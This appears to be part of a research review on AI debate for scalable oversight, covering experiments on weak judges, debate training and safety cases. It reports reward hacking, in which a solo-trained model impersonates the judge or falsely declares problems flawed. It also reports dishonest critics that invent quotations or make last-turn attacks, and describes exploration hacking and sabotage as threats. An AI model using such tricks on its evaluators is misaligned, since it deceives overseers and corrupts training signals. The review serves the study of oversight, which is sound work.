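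In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) looked for conditions in which debate does help in such cases. One model, the proposer, solved either a competitive programming problem or a puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, which asks for the rule that turns one coloured grid into another. A critic then agreed or disagreed with the solution and gave reasons. A weaker model, which could see the problem and the solution, judged whether the solution was correct. The comparison was a form of consultancy in which the proposer defended its own solution without a critic, so no model had to argue for something it considered false.

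They scored the judges by macro-F1, because plain accuracy flatters a judge who approves everything. For each of the two verdicts, "correct" and "incorrect", one first calculates

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the verdict "correct", precision is the share of approved solutions that are right, and recall is the share of right solutions that the judge approves. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 scores for "correct" and "incorrect". If 90 out of 100 solutions are right and the judge approves all 100, its accuracy is 90%. Its F1 scores are 0.95 for "correct" and 0 for "incorrect", so its macro-F1 is only 0.47.

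| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points of macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) |

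In the three pairings where accuracy improved, judges approved wrong solutions 7 to 10 percentage points less often. This improvement is the most useful for training, because approving a wrong solution trains the system to produce more like it.

Elasky and colleagues found that in the pairings where debate helped, the critic was better at telling right solutions from wrong ones than the judge was when it saw only the solution, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other pairings, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended to repeat the critic's claims instead of testing them. In a sample of correct verdicts by the gpt-oss judge, it had verified the solution for itself in 82% of consultancies but only 31% of debates, so a second opinion seems to have made that judge check less.

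A further test supports the first of these conditions. When Elasky and colleagues replaced the Qwen3.5-35B judge with the larger model that was also arguing, the gain from debate fell from 14.0 points to 3.3, because the larger judge was much better at judging without a critic but no better at judging debates. With the original judge, a simpler prompt cut the gain from 14.0 points to 7.3. The study tested only five pairings, and only the three most capable gained from debate, so general ability could explain much of the pattern.

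The critic's opening statement produced the whole gain, and rebuttals made no difference. Unlike in the 2018 game, the critic could agree with the proposer, and both could win. In the comments on *When does debate help a weak judge*, a LessWrong forum post about these experiments, one commenter objected that this was "just a scaffolded grader" and that scalable oversight needs tests with real adversaries. Elasky and colleagues replied that they had meant to study a collaborative game. The objection is a good one. In recursive reward modeling, the reviewing agent provides a single honest critique, so the result supports that proposal at least as much as it supports debate.

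### People and AI models as judges

Most of these later experiments used an AI model in place of a human judge. People differ from models in ways that might matter. For example, they often have an opinion before the debate begins.

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, recruited 34 people with mainstream views about COVID-19 and 34 sceptics. The participants judged claims such as that homemade cloth masks block less than surgical ones. Two copies of GPT-4o with access to reference sources argued for and against each claim over three rounds. Debate raised the judges' accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and the two groups improved by almost the same amount. After consultancy, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

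Debate therefore finished ten points ahead of consultancy but improved on the judges' own first answers by only seven. The rest of the lead comes from how consultancy works. About half of the judges who started with the right answer gave it up when the adviser argued against it, and about three quarters of those who started with the wrong answer switched to the right one when the adviser argued for it. Judges would have done much better with a single adviser who usually told the truth than with one who had to defend a falsehood half the time. Michael and colleagues designed consultancy as a worst case, so debate's lead over it is weak evidence of how debate would compare with an ordinary, mostly honest assistant.

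Rahman and colleagues then had GPT-4o judge the debates using personas, with ages, education, politics and COVID-19 beliefs taken from the human participants. GPT-4o was right 78.5% of the time with a persona and 69.8% without one, compared with 70.1% for people. But GPT-4o also did the debating, so the experiment does not show that a weaker model can supervise a stronger one.

Carro, Mester and colleagues reported a different pattern in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). Their questions covered ten technologies that few people know well, such as mirror life (organisms built from mirror-image molecules) and exascale computers. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for both a true and a false statement, and the judge chose between them before and after the debate. The study included 507 people, but the main result comes from the 92 who judged a debate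 alone and then answered the same question again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, as 19 people switched from the wrong answer to the right one and four switched the other way. Among 80 people who heard a single adviser, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, while average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100.

The improvement is statistically significant, but the judges were still not very reliable. With 92 people, their final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than the 50% expected from guessing. Much of the gain came from people who began with a false belief about the technology in general. Of these, 20% chose the right statement before the debate and 44% did afterwards. The gain was larger when Carro and colleagues combined judgements by sorting participants into groups of three and weighting each vote by the voter's confidence. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

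They also suggest, on weak evidence, that what people learned carried over to related questions about the same technology. Accuracy was 50.6% on the questions before the debate and 58.4% on different questions after it, and the second figure was not significantly above chance.

AI judges were far more accurate at the start and gained less. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that narrowly missed statistical significance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues also told some models to hold a true or a false belief about the technology. Debate helped Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 slightly less accurate when the belief was false.

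The two studies of prior beliefs differ in too many ways to compare directly. Rahman and colleagues chose a subject on which people had strong opinions, let the judges question the debaters, and had each person judge several claims. In the study by Carro and colleagues, people read one finished debate on an unfamiliar subject. For their AI judges, Rahman and colleagues used personas to imitate particular people, while Carro and colleagues mostly just told the model what to believe. If that model's answer stays the same after a debate, the instruction may be the reason.

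Still, in both studies the best AI judges ended up more accurate than the people. Carro and colleagues think their models had probably met the relevant facts in training, which left debate little to add. In the hidden-text experiments, an AI judge could not know the answer in advance, so it had much more to gain. This explanation fits the finding that a critic helps only if it is better than the judge, but does not explain why Gemma lost 25 points. Carro and colleagues suggest that the smallest models are too weak to evaluate the arguments, as Kenton and colleagues found for judges far below the debaters' level. But people were presumably also far below Claude Opus 4.5's level on these subjects, and they improved.

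### Cooperation instead of contest

If a weak judge cannot follow a debate between experts, the experts could try to resolve their disagreement themselves. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had two AI advisers look for the exact point on which they disagreed, examine the evidence on that point, and change their answers if persuaded. The judge saw the discussion and gave the final answer. The team took questions from three expert-level exam sets and kept only those that exactly one adviser got right at first.

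Judges were right 62.1% of the time after this cooperative procedure and 49.2% after a standard debate. One of the two advisers always started with the right answer, so a judge who picked an adviser at random would have scored 50%. Debate therefore did not help these judges decide whom to believe. They did better, at 57.0%, when the advisers made their cases separately and did not reply to each other.

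The cooperative procedure succeeded largely because the advisers usually settled the answer themselves. They agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and when they did, the judge, GPT-4o-mini, accepted their answer in 605 of 607 cases. The score therefore mostly measures how often two AI advisers reached the right answer through discussion. It was also slightly below the 64.6% that the better adviser in each pair achieved alone.

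Jiang and colleagues assume that the advisers are trying to be honest, and say that both procedures are vulnerable if one adviser is not. Irving and colleagues designed debate for cases where that assumption can't be made. If two advisers share a mistake or an interest in hiding something, a procedure that rewards agreement gives neither of them a reason to tell the judge. Even with honest advisers, the advantage of cooperation over debate depended on a weak judge. When Jiang and colleagues used stronger judges with one of the two pairs of advisers, debate did about three points better.

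## Whether the gains survive training and extend to late outcomes

Most of the experiments on judges used debaters that had not been trained against the judge. Training against the judge is a harder test. If a judge wrongly approves one answer in twenty, the errors may hardly matter as long as the debaters aren't looking for them. But a system rewarded for the judge's approval tends to find arguments that fool the judge, and can then reuse them on other questions.

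Samuel Arnesen, David Rein and Julian Michael, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained a small language model to win debates about QuALITY stories that the judge could not read. The judge was GPT-4 Turbo, fine-tuned on people's verdicts from earlier debate experiments. After the debater was trained, the judge's accuracy rose by about four percentage points. Training a model to persuade the judge without an opponent, a setup called consultancy, brought no such improvement. However, most of debate's lead over consultancy disappeared when the judge read one-sided cases for both answers, so the rebuttals seem to have mattered less than hearing both sides.

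### Training against a weaker judge

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained much stronger models at Google DeepMind on competition-style mathematics problems that the judge could see in full. (RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI model supplies the reward.) Alice, a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, wrote a solution, and Bob, the same model with a different prompt, wrote a critique. The smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite read both and voted eight times on whether Alice's final answer was correct. If six votes went to Alice, Alice's reward was 0.75 and Bob's was 0.25.

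Training updated Alice and Bob together but left the judge frozen. The judge could solve about 67% of the held-out problems itself. Alice started slightly below that level and soon passed it.

The single-player comparison removed Bob, so the judge saw only Alice's solution. A third version rewarded Alice for matching the true answers, which gave a rough ceiling. At its best, the model trained alone solved 72.6% of the held-out problems, the model trained by debate solved 74.7%, and the model trained on the true answers solved 77.3%. Debate therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training alone and training on the true answers (2.1 of 4.7 points).

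The two-point gain is small, and the difference after the peak matters more. When Alice trained alone, her accuracy fell after the peak while her reward kept rising. With Bob, her accuracy levelled off near its peak. This matters because a developer who lacks the true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, and so cannot know to stop training then.

The solo model, Alice, used crude tricks. It wrote remarks in the judge's voice, used authoritative language, or declared the problem flawed. By the time training was 30% complete, about 90% of its solutions impersonated the judge. Meanwhile, the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

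Kenton and colleagues tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC. It is 1 if every verdict is right and about 0 if the verdicts are unrelated to the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP and FP are the numbers of right and wrong solutions that the judge approves, and TN and FN are the numbers of wrong and right solutions that it rejects. Suppose that 70 out of 100 solutions are right both early and late in training, but the judge becomes easier to fool:

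| Stage | Right solutions approved | Wrong solutions approved | Approval rate | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 65 of 70 | 10 of 30 | 75% | 0.63 |
| Late | 68 of 70 | 28 of 30 | 96% | 0.09 |

Alice's reward has gone up by 21 points, although she has learned no mathematics. In the actual experiment, MCC fell steadily when Alice trained alone and stayed stable for much longer under debate.

The size of the effect is uncertain. Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs and three solo runs, and acknowledge that their statistics overstate the certainty because repeated attempts at the same problem are not independent. The debate runs used a quarter of the solo runs' learning rate, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so some of debate's apparent stability may come from slower training.

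The team also weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting its written verdict to fewer than fifty words. Without a critique, Alice fooled this judge sooner than the normal one. Adding a critique slowed the decline in her accuracy, and letting her reply slowed it further, so that her accuracy nearly matched its level with the normal judge and a critique alone. Elasky and colleagues had found no benefit from rebuttals, but their debaters had not been training against the judge.

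Two other remedies failed. One was to show the judge two solutions and ask which was better, the kind of comparison reward models commonly learn from. In a preliminary test, Alice learned to exploit this judge even faster.

### A critic that misleads the judge

Debate worked in this experiment only because Kenton and colleagues limited how much Bob could write. In early runs without a limit, his critiques grew longer and he won on almost every problem, because the judge was biased towards long answers. Limits of 50, 100 and 150 words all prevented this. The team thinks debate training will probably lead the players to hack the judge unless some rule restrains them.

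Even with the limit, some of Bob's criticism was dishonest. He found real gaps in Alice's reasoning, but he also quibbled about the wording of problems, such as whether a number had to be real or could be complex. He invented quotations when the judge was weakened. One version of his prompt told him to confirm correct solutions. He often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because he got no reward for it.

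Kenton and colleagues compare their result with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026), who trained Qwen models on easier mathematics problems with a weaker judge. The proposer's solutions became more accurate in that experiment too. But the critic learned to attack every solution in harsh, emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more correct ones. In longer debates, the critic sometimes agreed with the solution at first, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

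The solutions could improve while the judge got worse because reinforcement learning mostly needs better attempts to score higher than worse ones. A judge that approves 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones rejects most good work, but correct solutions still receive four times as much reward on average. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the Qwen model had little left to learn from its problems, which led Wells and colleagues to restrict its reasoning.

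How much the critic's behaviour matters depends on the purpose of debate. In a companion post with the same title as the DeepMind paper, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say they keep only Alice's first answer when the system is in use and discard the rest. They compare Bob, the critic, to a defence attorney who argues as strongly as possible whatever the facts. On this view, Bob may lie as long as his attacks force Alice to write solutions that survive them.

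Yet they also admit that Bob's bold type, capital letters and talk of catastrophic flaws do not inspire confidence, and that a word limit may stop him from explaining a subtle error. A judge that is swayed by capital letters is a concern for every task on which nobody can check Alice's answer. In mathematics, the experimenters could see that her answers were improving. On tasks they could not check, they would see only the verdicts, and could not tell from those whether Bob was catching errors or bluffing.

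A further test suggests that arguing for the truth gave a debater no great advantage with this judge. Kenton and colleagues froze Alice and trained Bob with the true answers. Bob learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the weaker judge of the right verdict, which is a different skill. The judge may have been too hard to persuade or too inconsistent for Bob to learn from.

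### Whether the critic needs training

Debate takes more resources than training one model, so it matters whether a fixed critic would work as well. Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment studied this in 2026 without training any models. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each of 28 programming, puzzle and formal mathematics questions, and selected those that a weaker judge scored highest. This imitates training because a larger pool is more likely to contain wrong solutions that the judge scores highly.

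On the programming questions, selecting more strongly for the judge's score without a critic made the chosen solutions less accurate, even as their scores rose. Adding a critic fixed this. Choosing the critiques that lowered the judge's score most, rather than using unselected ones, made almost no difference to accuracy. If that holds in real training, much of the benefit comes from having a critic at all, and little from the competition between critic and solver.

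Kenton and colleagues found the opposite in preliminary runs, where frozen critics did no better than no critic. This could be because selection works on each question separately, while in training a trick that succeeds on one question can spread to others. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their data, the ability to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than mathematical skill did. They suggest that a judge's exploitable errors are much the same from question to question. A frozen critic would be another fixed target for Alice, so real training probably needs a critic that learns, though neither experiment settles this.

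### AI judges and the safety case

The 2018 proposal relied on people's verdicts, given directly or through a reward model. Arnesen and colleagues stayed close to this by fine-tuning their judge on human verdicts, while the DeepMind team used an ordinary smaller model as its judge. Brown-Cohen and Kenton argue that people cannot supply verdicts quickly enough when a single attempt at a task may run to millions of tokens. They expect each generation of AI systems to judge the next, while people write the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol.

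Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, set out what a developer would have to show before relying on such training. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. The sketch, from the UK AI Security Institute, imagines an AI agent that does AI research in an isolated data centre. It might work for twelve hours and send back something like a research paper. The danger is that it sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. The developer would have to defend four claims:

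1. Training has taught the system to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. A system that plays this well gives wrong answers in only a small fraction of cases.
3. The fraction stays small when the system is in use, because debate and training continue.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

In the DeepMind experiment, Kenton and colleagues matched versions of Alice and Bob from different points in training to see whether the players were still improving. After about 40% of the run, neither player gained much from facing a slightly earlier version of its opponent. But Bob's slow progress with the true answers suggests they may have settled into a stable way of playing without finding the best one.

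Buhl and colleagues worry particularly about exploration hacking, in which a system deliberately avoids certain strong arguments so that training will not reinforce them. In the nearest test, which was mild, Kenton and colleagues prompted Alice to give wrong answers. At first she did, and once she wrote that she was supposed to. Training soon overrode the instruction because solving the problem was an easier way to win. A system with its own hidden aim might behave differently, which the team leaves to future work.

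The experiment offers encouraging evidence for the claim about wrong answers, since the judge's verdicts stayed informative during training. But the debate-trained model still got a quarter of the problems wrong at its peak, and the sketch requires a known limit on errors. It also requires a judge without large systematic biases. If the judge imitates people, it must do so faithfully, and the people must be reliable on the questions they are asked. Buhl and colleagues expect getting good human input to be one of the hardest parts. Random mistakes should cancel out over a long training run, but debaters can exploit a consistent bias, as they did with the bias towards long critiques.

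The experiments provide no evidence for the claims about continued use and tolerable errors. In the sketch, the system debates every answer and action while in use and is retrained regularly, whereas Brown-Cohen and Kenton drop Bob after training. For errors to be tolerable, the most harm a single decision could do, multiplied by the number of decisions before the next retraining, must be small compared with everything at stake. If each decision can waste at most $1,000 of computing time and the system is retrained every 50 decisions, the most it can waste between retrainings is $50,000, which an AI company could bear. Releasing a new gene into an ecosystem fails this test because that one decision could do too much harm.

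### Outcomes that arrive after the verdict

Arnesen, Kenton, Wells, Gould and their colleagues all used questions whose answers the experimenters could check immediately. None of these experiments tested debate on a forecast, a research proposal or a plan and then scored the verdict when the results came in. Brown-Cohen and Kenton want to move on to tasks without clear answers and suggest using a more powerful AI judge in place of the ground truth, but that judge could only forecast an outcome twenty years away.

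Barnes and Christiano pointed out that experts can know things they cannot defend step by step. Buhl and colleagues think this is likely true of research taste, the sense of which projects are worth pursuing. If so, a debate over research plans could reject the better plan because the worse one is easier to argue for.

Research proposals are a useful test of how well AI models judge such things unaided. For *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026), Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for AI safety research, and experienced researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers first scored each set alone, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. The benchmark keeps only pairs of proposals whose scores differed by at least two points and were given with strong confidence.

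That left 92 pairs. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the highest-scoring model, agreed with the experts on 60% of them, while another human researcher would agree on an estimated 77%. Almost all the models scored within two standard deviations of chance. Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents. With so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points either way, so the scores don't reliably show which model judges best.

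A commenter on the forum version of *TASTE* objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion, so the models may not have had a fair chance. The more important limitation is that the labels are the researchers' opinions, because nobody carried out the projects in the 92 pairs to see which succeeded. The researchers agreed more often when they changed their scores after a discussion, but they may have been agreeing on a mistake. A model that predicted the results better than the researchers would lose points wherever it disagreed with them.

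Models do better when a proposal has a definite flaw. *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) pairs experiment designs from published papers with versions that each contain one methodological error. Claude Opus 5 identified the sounder design 77.9% of the time. Models often chose flawed versions that looked more specific, transparent or conventional, and a persuasive debater could exploit this. Even a perfect score would not show that a model can tell which experiments are worth running, because a sound design can still produce nothing useful.

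Research judgement is easier to score when results come back during the work. For *TasteVal* (2026), 24 experienced researchers designed experiments and interpreted the results with the help of an AI coding agent, under fixed limits on time and computing power. The best human attempt at each task became the standard for AI systems. Participants in such a test can drop a bad idea as soon as an experiment fails, which is impossible when the first result is years away.

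A few researchers have begun to compare AI judgement with later events. *IdeaTaste* (2026) gave models the research literature as it stood in 2025, had them write proposals, and compared these with what researchers published in 2026. The models covered similar tasks and methods but rarely proposed the same concrete approaches. *LLMs don't have superhuman research taste* tests how well models predict which research will prove useful, measuring usefulness by how quickly papers gather citations. Both measures partly reward guessing what other researchers will find interesting, and neither gives credit for an idea that would have worked but that researchers neglected.

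*Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's description of a more direct design. OpenAI collected 21 unpublished results from experiments that seven academics had already run. A model reads about each experiment and a hypothesis, then estimates the probability that the result supports the hypothesis. Its estimates can be checked against results it cannot have seen in training. Researchers could test debate the same way, by having a judge give a probability before and after hearing both sides and comparing each with the actual result. They would need far more than 21 cases, and experiments that finish within a year or two would still provide little evidence about whether debate helps a judge predict the state of an ecosystem in twenty years.
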